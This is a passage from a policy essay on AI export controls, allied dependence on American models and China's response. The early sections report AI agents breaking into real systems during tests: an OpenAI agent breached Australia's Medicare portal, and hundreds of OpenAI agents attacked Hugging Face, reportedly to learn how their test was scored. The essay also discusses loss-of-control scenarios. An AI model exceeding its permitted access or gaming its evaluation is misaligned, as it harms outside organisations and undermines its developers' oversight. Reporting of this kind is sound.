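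OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, including the four weeks it took to send the email after recording the incident. But Australian officials took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and the government's own systems had failed to detect the break-in. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new precautions.

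### Hugging Face and the other break-ins

Three weeks after the Medicare incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers around the world use to share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

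The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

Other developers have had similar accidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. One of them, Mythos 5, published malicious code that ran on 15 systems. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The Insider counts Google as at least the fourth big developer to admit such a case in 2026, with Meta among the other three.

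An organisation cannot protect itself from these incidents by refusing to buy American AI. Even if the European hospital used none, an agent being tested in California could still get into its website. Most measures an importing country can use to control its dependence on AI, such as choosing suppliers or negotiating contracts, do not help against such incidents.

AISI recorded 19 such unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. This rate comes from one set of tests and cannot be applied to ordinary use, where a model may be drafting letters and have no system to break into. But companies run enormous numbers of agents, and even if only one run in a million went wrong, a billion runs would produce a thousand incidents.

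### How serious could a loss of control become?

In all these cases, the developers could still stop their agents once they knew what was happening. Some researchers fear that AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experts who consider this implausible, others who consider it likely, and a third group who think it fairly unlikely but so harmful that governments should prepare for it anyway.

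According to the report, existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control on that scale, though their ability to work alone was improving. The report was published in February 2026, before the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own agents. Events since then have not settled the disagreement. They show that agents sometimes ignore limits their developers set and that the developers can take weeks to notice, but not that an agent could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

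Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that the Medicare breach looked like "a significant escalation in seriousness" from earlier incidents, according to Cyprus Mail. That seems right about the target, a government health system, but the attack on Hugging Face involved many more agents.

### Would a bar on foreign users have prevented the harm?

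The table shows how barring all foreigners from the best American models, as Washington tried to do with Fable and Mythos in June, would affect each danger.

| Danger | Who or what caused it | Would a bar on foreign users have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's spying | Foreign hackers using a hosted model | Perhaps, if Anthropic could have identified them |
| Network attacks like those AISI simulated | Potentially any user | It would delay foreign attackers but not stop American ones |
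| A novice making a dangerous virus | Potentially any user | It would delay foreign novices but not stop American ones |
| The Medicare break-in | OpenAI's own agent | No |
| The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's own agents, during a test | No |
| The break-ins disclosed by Anthropic and Google | The developers' own models, during tests | No |

GTG-1002 is the strongest case for a bar on access, but Anthropic already barred users in China, and the hackers gained access anyway. Stricter identity checks might have delayed them, but an intelligence service can usually find someone with the right passport to open an account.

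Anthropic was able to stop the campaign because Claude was running on the company's servers. It noticed the suspicious activity, spent ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts and warned some of the victims. Nobody could have done this if the hackers had downloaded an open-weight model. In this case, monitoring what customers did was more useful than a rule about where they came from.

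A ban on hosted access would also lose much of its value as freely available models improved. In 2026 AISI tested an open-weight model and found its hacking skills four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap has stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model about as good as Mythos Preview probably appeared between August and November 2026. Foreign hackers could download that model regardless of what Washington decided about hosted access.

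A six-month delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time to fix their systems. Cyber Daily reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to install security updates faster, because AI is shortening the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it. But defenders need good models to find the flaws, and a bar on all foreigners takes these models away from foreign defenders, such as a French power company, as well as from criminals.

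Developers can gain the same delay by giving a powerful model first to vetted organisations in any country. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos, although the list Commerce approved in June included only American organisations. Vetting users by what they do takes more work than excluding them by nationality, but it also covers Americans. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

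None of this helps with agents that break out of their developers' own tests. OpenAI's agent could reach a server in Australia, an American ally, without OpenAI selling anything abroad, because anyone with an internet connection can reach one. The timing shows how poorly these measures fit the danger. The unreleased agent got into the Medicare portal on the afternoon of 18 June, Washington time, six days after the order against Anthropic's two models over an alleged jailbreak. OpenAI did not record the break-in for weeks.

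### Could licences make developers more careful?

Supporters of export licensing can reply that Washington rarely needs to keep an export ban in place, because the threat of one lets the government demand safer products from companies that want foreign customers. Anthropic earns over a third of its revenue abroad, so permission to export is worth a great deal to it. Officials could require better safeguards, independent tests or prompt accident reports in return.

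The June order gives this argument some support. Anthropic might have trained its new filter and promised to cooperate on future releases without an order, but probably not within eighteen days.

Licensing might also apply to work inside the companies, since Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department could claim that a company needs a licence before a Canadian engineer in San Francisco works on an unreleased model, and then make safer testing a condition of granting it. This would be an odd way to regulate safety, because a company could avoid the condition without making its tests safer, by staffing the project with Americans.

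So far, officials have focused on what customers might do with a released model. For example, they asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. Two days after the date OpenAI eventually set for that release, OpenAI agents began attacking Hugging Face from inside a test. Even a strict release licence comes too late to prevent accidents during development.

British advice has the same gap. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that a breach like the Australian one was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain. He told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026). But the Medicare agent was experimental, and OpenAI had not released it. To prevent that incident, the company would have had to secure its internal runs or watch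 them closely enough to stop the agent in time.

Washington could write such requirements into its licences, but it would decide which dangers to cover. Anthropic committed in June to tell the US government about malicious activity, but that commitment did not bind OpenAI or require anyone to warn a foreign victim. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone when an agent causes a breach. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

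Chiodo thinks governments should start by enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Prosecutors may find that difficult, because such laws usually punish people who intend to gain access, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties in Australia, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Albanese's government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the harm.

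## How do allies and partners see their dependence?

European politicians had warned for years that the US government could switch off American technology. In the twelve months before the June order, they usually cited one man's email account as an example.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, mainly because of the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions bar American companies from serving him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

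Microsoft said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court and had stayed in contact with it throughout the process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Nobody disputes that Khan lost his account, but the public statements don't establish whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court did it to protect everyone else's service. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

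Washington singled out one person, and his colleagues kept their email, so it is wrong to say, as people often do, that an American company shut down an international court. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) mentions another official in the same situation, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, who has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. The council, which advises the French government, also cites Adobe, which announced in 2019 that it would close its Venezuelan customers' accounts to comply with an order from Trump. Washington gave the company a licence to continue a few weeks later.

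Microsoft had already tried to reassure European customers by promising in April 2025 to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise has some value, but a lawsuit takes months. When Anthropic received its order a little over a year later, it had ninety minutes to comply, and it did so.

### What the June order changed

The French council still considers a large or lasting cut-off of office software and cloud hosting unlikely. It calls the restrictions on Fable and Mythos unprecedented and says that with them Washington in effect began to treat large language models as strategic assets. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

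The European Commission first responded within two days, on 14 June, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", as quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

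She wanted Europe to regain access to the models and also to need them less, two aims that are in tension. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, took much the same position. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), he hoped for close coordination with the American government and said that Europe had to catch up.

Politicians outside government were much angrier, though they didn't have to find the money for a European model or persuade Washington to restore an American one. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, collects statements from most of the likely candidates for the French presidency. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*,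 notes that Geert Wilders joined the calls for AI sovereignty in the Netherlands.

### The summit at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order was in force. Three diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne of Reuters that the leaders had discussed a possible exemption that would let "trusted partners" use the restricted American models despite the ban on foreigners. The partners might be countries or companies, and they would use the models mainly to strengthen their defences against hackers. One diplomat said that several delegates had raised the idea around the opening dinner, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

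President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that the scheme was in America's own interest, because nobody would buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She said both sides gained when Europeans could safely use the best models, and praised American efforts to make AI companies behave responsibly.

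Macron expected progress on broadening access within weeks. The leaders' joint statement only asked officials and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). When Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, the allies still had no scheme.

Britain asked for its own exemption, but Downing Street was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Few governments had a better claim, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In public, British ministers have talked more about the dangers of AI than about dependence. In July Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, said AI could become the "greatest security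 challenge of the next decade". The trade publication Computer Weekly was blunter about dependence. Its *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) argued that the government cannot rely on allies and should fix the funding of British start-ups.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access to Mythos when the order arrived. The Next Web contradicts itself on whether the agency had already gained access. By mid-September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that ENISA could use and test the majority of the most advanced models, according to Dünya Gazetesi's *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine net mesaj*.

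### Europe's laws and Europe's access

The Commission has not offered to change its laws in exchange for access. The White House had pressed it for months before June to relax digital rules that American companies dislike. In April the Commission agreed to a "digital dialogue", and Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reported that the United States would have some involvement in how the EU carries out the rules, but the rules were not negotiable. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told Euronews (2026) that he could not "give anything that concerns our legislation".

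The June order did not change this position. Regnier said in September that the Commission wanted the newest models in Europe but would not compromise on safety standards. At the end of that month, Virkkunen said the EU would keep applying its rules while seeking an international agreement that Washington opposes, according to *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին* (2026) on the Armenian site mitk.am.

Repealing a law under pressure in return for guaranteed access to American AI would be a bad trade for Europe, even if it may look unrealistic to ask for the guarantee without giving something up. The US government could withdraw that access within an afternoon, and a parliament may then need years to pass the law again.

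### Canada, India, Japan and South Korea

Canada's government had made reducing its dependence official policy before June. In February 2026 it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to build AI capacity and rely less on outside suppliers. In April, Prime Minister Mark Carney and the Finnish president agreed to expand computing capacity and explore working together on frontier models, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*.

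The June order affected Canadians even when they worked in the United States. Christakis quotes a former American official who found it "absurd" that Washington allowed advanced chips to go to China but stopped Canadians from using a leading model on American soil.

At Evian, where India was a guest, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. India had joined Pax Silica, the American declaration on AI supply chains, in February, as part of repairing relations with the United States after a difficult year, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). At the signing in New Delhi, the American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg said that the members "say no to weaponised dependency", as ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reported. He presumably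 meant dependency on China. Indian users lost access to Fable less than four months after the signing.

The positions of Japan and South Korea are easier to judge from what they have signed. Both were founding members of Pax Silica, and both sent their leaders to the lunch at Evian with the heads of the AI companies. In November both signed the San Francisco Declaration, a commitment to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The EU and Canada did not sign. Japan and South Korea appear to want a place inside the American system of controls, while the EU and Canada put more effort into reducing their need for it.

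### The Gulf states

The Emirates have gone furthest in committing themselves to American technology. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," their ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). In July the United States moved the country into the export category it reserves for its closest partners. It normally requires members of that category to belong to international export-control groups; the Emirates are the only member that does not, and Saudi Arabia did not get in, according to Communicate Online's *US export policy shift opens new chapter for UAE's AI ambitions*.

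*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the country, found that Emirati officials accept the national security case for American controls. The officials also want to help run the controls. The two governments have a working group on carrying out export controls, and at its meeting in March they agreed to "deepen technical exchanges", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42, the state-backed Emirati AI company, has built secure data centres, and its cloud division, Core42, says American officials and Microsoft helped shape their design. G42 is also discussing a shared monitoring system with its American partners.

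This gives the Emirates some say in how the controls work, but Washington still sets them. Under the July rule, exporters still need a licence to send top AI chips to anyone in the country except G42, Core42 and other approved companies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* nonetheless says that the rule gave the Emirates "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology. G42 and Core42's own approval expires in April 2027 unless they renew it or become American companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Export lawyers told the publication that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares.

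Other Emirati officials sound less committed than the ambassador. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president, said in October that a country that cannot control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the UAE uses the best closed models and builds its own open ones, which looks like hedging. The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026) reports that Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, expects more governments to build models because they are "not going to be at the mercy of a company".

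### Does integration give allies leverage?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, argues that deeper integration gives allies leverage. If American companies sell, build data centres and buy parts in Europe, cutting off Europe's access to American AI would hurt them too, which should make the US government hesitate to do it.

This argument weakened in June 2026, when Britain, which was about as integrated as an ally can be, could not get an exemption for even one agency. Britain had already learned that Washington could use a technology partnership as leverage. The two countries signed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, and the Trump administration suspended it that December over unrelated trade disputes.

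The EU gained a concession by holding back from Pax Silica. France had objected to the EU's joining and gave way only after Washington informally assured it that members would not have to copy American export controls. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners 2026) gives the example of chip-making machines from ASML, a Dutch company that the American chip industry cannot do without. But when Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, he mainly requested guaranteed access to American chips and models, and he did not get even an informal guarantee.

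These two results suggest that Leicht's argument holds better for suppliers than for customers. Europe had some influence over controls on the machines it makes, but none over access to the models it buys. South Korea may be in a stronger position than Britain or France, because its companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. But halting supplies would take longer to have an effect than cutting off a model. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, Nvidia could use up its stocks first, while Samsung would lose one of its best customers.

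Very few countries could offer the United States as much as the Emirates have, so their case gives only limited support to Leicht's argument. They bought American technology and got a better legal status, but they have also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, they host American forces, and the July rule specifically cited their help in the war with Iran. Washington also responded to their integration, the deepest of any partner, by suggesting that their leading AI company should stop being Emirati.

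Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A threat to close foreign markets works best on a company that earns a lot in them. So by buying more from Anthropic, Europeans may increase Washington's power over the company as much as their own power over Washington.

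### Can a country stockpile access?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from Leicht. He argues that integration leaves allies exposed because a supplier can revoke access to a model immediately and the customer cannot stockpile it. Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel that advises on the EU's AI Act (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but his argument is not the Commission's official position.

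The events in June most clearly confirmed the part of this argument about speed. A country that imports gas can fill its storage tanks before the winter and draw on them while it negotiates, but a hospital that relies on Mythos can't store next year's answers in advance, so losing access affects it immediately.

A government could keep copies of the best open-weight models as a substitute, along with enough chips to run them for its hospitals and power companies. But the stored models would fall further behind newer ones every month, which matters most to the country's cyber-defenders.

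Elina Valtonen, Finland's foreign minister, accepts much of this. Finland keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medicine, and she would treat computing capacity similarly, though she admits it can't be stored like grain because machines age and software changes. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, she proposes that close allies work out which systems they cannot do without, agree on what must stay available in a crisis, and test the arrangements beforehand. She is not asking Europe to build frontier models, and notes that Meta is spending about $125 billion on chips this year and still struggles to catch up. The French council disagrees and wants Europe to set aside public computing power for European frontier research.

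The June order was a weak test of the harm a cut-off does. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any foreign hospital or bank could have relied on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The damage would be far greater if Washington withdrew every American model after European hospitals had spent three years building their systems around them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that integration increases this danger, though Leicht can answer that it also increases what the United States would lose.

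The disagreement depends largely on whether American officials consider lost foreign sales and allies' reactions before they act. In June they gave Anthropic ninety minutes and did not consult or warn their allies, according to Christakis. A government acting that quickly is unlikely to have thought long about sales or about how Macron would react. But the order lasted only eighteen days, which is some evidence that these consequences mattered to Washington later.

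### Was it a kill switch?

Several commentators think Europeans misread the order. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that Washington never aimed it at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. They then turned to export law, which distinguishes foreigners from Americans, because it was the only legal tool they could use immediately. Fortune (2026) similarly suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreign use than with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

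Reiners, writing for CEPA, another Washington think tank, calls the fears "overblown" for a different reason. Reiners argues that the White House could coerce its allies in ways that cost less than forcing America's most profitable companies to shut off their services. Valtonen, the only serving minister in this group, also warns against overestimating the risk. She says a supplier has good reason not to cut off customers who can easily take their data to a competitor.

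Christakis is probably right about the motive. The order proved only that the US government would disrupt a service that Europeans happened to use. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, overstated the case when he claimed it had proved that the government would disrupt digital services to target Europe.

But Christakis also relies on Americans having lost access to the models, which stopped being true on 26 June. For the next four days, selected American organisations could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, while European organisations doing the same work could not. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original ban had also shut out cyber-defenders among America's international partners.

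The motive for a cut-off also matters less to customers than Christakis's article might suggest. A French power company that loses its best security tool is equally exposed whether the US government was angry with the French government or with Anthropic. An accidental cut-off may be harder to prevent, because the victim did nothing to provoke it and so has no behaviour to change. Valtonen's point about suppliers has a similar limit. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers in June, but it cut them off because its government told it to.

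Reiners's argument is stronger on deliberate coercion. A president who wanted to punish Europe would probably start with tariffs, which bring in money and can change from week to week. The Khan case suggests a more likely form of pressure, in which Washington sanctions particular officials or companies and American suppliers drop them one at a time. This would never look like a single shutoff, and most Europeans would not notice it.

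### What governments sign, fund and buy

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, thirteen days after the order and five days before Lutnick withdrew it. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty" and does not mention the models that Europeans could not use that day. When reporters at the signing event in Washington asked about the restrictions on Anthropic, a State Department representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

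The order does not seem to have put other governments off either. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in the same week, as Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August, up from seven at the launch. These signatures are limited evidence of enthusiasm, since a government gives up almost nothing by signing the declaration.

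Spending is a better guide to what governments believe, and most of them are paying for both independence and American technology.

| Government | Pax Silica | Support for domestic AI | American supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Joined June 2026 | Planned fund of €20 billion for very large AI data centres | Nvidia chips in JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer |
| United Kingdom | Founding member | Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million | $30 billion of investment promised by Microsoft in 2025 |
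| Canada | Not among the members The National named in June | C$2 billion computing strategy | CoreWeave, an American company, runs the data centre that Ottawa subsidised for the Canadian developer Cohere |
| Japan | Founding member | Subsidies for training Japanese models | Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors |
| South Korea | Founding member | State contest to build a national model | Plans by the government and companies to buy over 260,000 Nvidia chips |
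| India | Joined February 2026 | National AI programme of about $1.2 billion, which backs the developer Sarvam | Largely Nvidia chips in the programme's shared computing pool |
| United Arab Emirates | Joined January 2026 | Falcon models, from a state research institute | Nvidia chips and a planned five-gigawatt campus with American partners |
| Saudi Arabia | Not among the members The National named in June | Humain, a state-owned AI company | American approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips |

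The public's view is harder to establish. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. These answers are only indirect evidence of how people see their dependence, because someone can distrust American regulation and still be happy to use ChatGPT. The survey also took place more than a year before the June order.

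Even the independent projects rely on American parts. When Valtonen listed Europe's strengths in her speech, she began with LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland that serves researchers across the continent. Its processors come from AMD, a Californian company. The French council also worries that American technology companies might take up most of the computing power in France's new data centres.

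Buying American chips is still a reasonable way to become less dependent on American models. If Washington banned AMD from selling to Finland tomorrow, the LUMI supercomputer would keep running, and the Finns would have several years to find a replacement. Governments that train their own models accept weaker ones in return for that time, and they pay for those models even if no one ever cuts off their access to American ones.

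## How do China and other rivals see American control?

Since October 2022, the United States has blocked sales of the most advanced American processors to China, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. China therefore cannot gain time as Finland does, by buying American processors and running them for years, and its officials have less reason than allied officials to be polite about American control.

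### China's objections

On 16 November 2026, the day of the new chip rule, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, apparently the San Francisco Declaration. Mao replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service.

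China had used similar language in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Three days before Mao spoke, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that he opposed stretching the idea of security too far (Minh Phương, *Trung Quốc*, 2026).

American officials lend this complaint some support by describing AI as a race. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and "we're going to keep it that way", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the security case is more than a pretext, because a Chinese state group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. Mao's answer does not address that danger.

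China objects to how Washington uses export controls, but it clearly accepts them as a tool and uses them itself. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule.

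### The Action Plan and the Shanghai organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. China's plan has thirteen points and is not binding. In it, China calls for more data centres and clean power, help for developing countries, shared technical standards and international open-source communities. On safety, China proposes grading AI risks, testing systems and sharing information about threats, with the United Nations as the main forum.

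The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The organisation will have its headquarters there. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, although WAICO is independent of the UN.

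The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. Arab48, an Arabic news site, also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports ten African and twelve Asian members. None of the founders named in these reports is in the G7.

Four months after the signing, the US Commerce Department restricted chip exports to two of the members, Indonesia and Brazil, in its November rule. Nothing suggests that Washington was punishing them for joining, but Brazilian officials who feared being cut off now have a better argument for keeping a Chinese supplier.

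WAICO can't yet offer them much. According to Xinhua, the agreement commits the organisation to promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its published aims do not include inspecting laboratories, halting dangerous models or guaranteeing members a supply of chips. Governments usually have to ratify such an agreement before the organisation can start work.

### Free models

China's most useful offer to other countries is the open models its companies publish. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best at the time on mathematics and programming. Alibaba has published a long series of Qwen models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones.

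Open weights suit Chinese companies for practical reasons. Many foreign governments don't want their data to go to China, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app within days of its becoming popular. A hospital that downloads the weights and runs the model on its own chips sends no data to China. This also helps Chinese developers that don't have enough chips to serve the whole world.

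Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded copy of a Chinese model, which makes such models a real alternative to American hosted ones. It could still block the export of later versions. Since 2020, the Commerce Ministry's catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export has included some AI, such as speech synthesis and personalised recommendations. In January 2026 the ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with its export rules.

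China does not seem to have used these powers to impose a general ban on publishing weights, and its laboratories kept publishing strong models in 2026. The ministry could add weights to the catalogue without a new law. It would have more reason to do so if Chinese models overtook American ones, or if officials decided that a model was too useful to foreign hackers.

### How much have the controls slowed China?

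American controls have probably delayed Chinese developers, though nobody can say by how long. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had some reason to blame the embargo for any weakness in his models, but China does have far less computing power than the United States.

People who think the controls have failed also often cite DeepSeek. It trained V3, the model underneath R1, on only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which suggests that clever engineering can make up for some of the chip shortage. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American controls, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. V3 therefore doesn't show what a Chinese laboratory could do without good American chips.

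Estimates of the American lead vary. Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only the hacking skills of an open-weight model and excludes models that Chinese companies keep private. The lead has many causes besides export controls, including American spending.

The controls have never fully kept restricted chips from Chinese companies, which have used smuggled chips and rented others abroad. This makes it hard to judge the policy by its results so far. Stricter controls might delay China longer, or they might lead Huawei to make good enough chips sooner.

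### Why China bought so few H200s

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But in July 2026 an American official called the sales minimal, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

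TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported Bessent's explanation that the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". Beijing has encouraged this effort. Its regulators reportedly told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop ordering a different Nvidia chip, one made for the Chinese market. A Chinese company that wants H200s may therefore have to go against its own government's wishes, in addition to meeting American requirements.

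The American terms, including the laboratory test for every shipment, could also have discouraged buyers. The H200 is also a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which a Chinese company could rent abroad until the November rule. If renting was the main reason H200 orders were weak, orders should rise in 2027 as the rule takes effect. If they stay low, Beijing's preference for domestic chips becomes the more likely explanation.

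The episode is good evidence that restrictions encourage substitution and that relaxing them does not quickly reverse it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump suggested to Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. A Chinese data-centre manager who believed him might delay a large order from Huawei, though managers who remember how often US policy has changed probably would not.

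For now, a Chinese company that refuses Nvidia's H200 in favor of domestic chips gives up computing power, because Huawei still produces far less than Nvidia.

### Customers who change supplier

American companies have turned away Chinese customers without a government order. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its API. Within days its Chinese competitors Alibaba and Zhipu were offering affected developers free use of their models and help switching, and the ban brought them new customers.

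Anthropic bars any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other places it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law can oblige Chinese-owned companies to hand over data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operate. The Singapore branch of a Chinese bank would have to use another model, even if its staff and customers were all Singaporean. Anthropic may well be right about the law, but it cannot tell whether that branch would ever receive such a demand.

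There is less evidence that restrictions have driven other countries to Chinese suppliers. The June order alarmed European politicians, yet several of their governments joined America's Pax Silica declaration while the order was still in force. Pax Silica has almost as many signatories as WAICO, but neither number shows what governments will buy. Download counts are better evidence, but people often choose Qwen because it is free and good rather than because they fear Washington.

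### How China supervises its own developers

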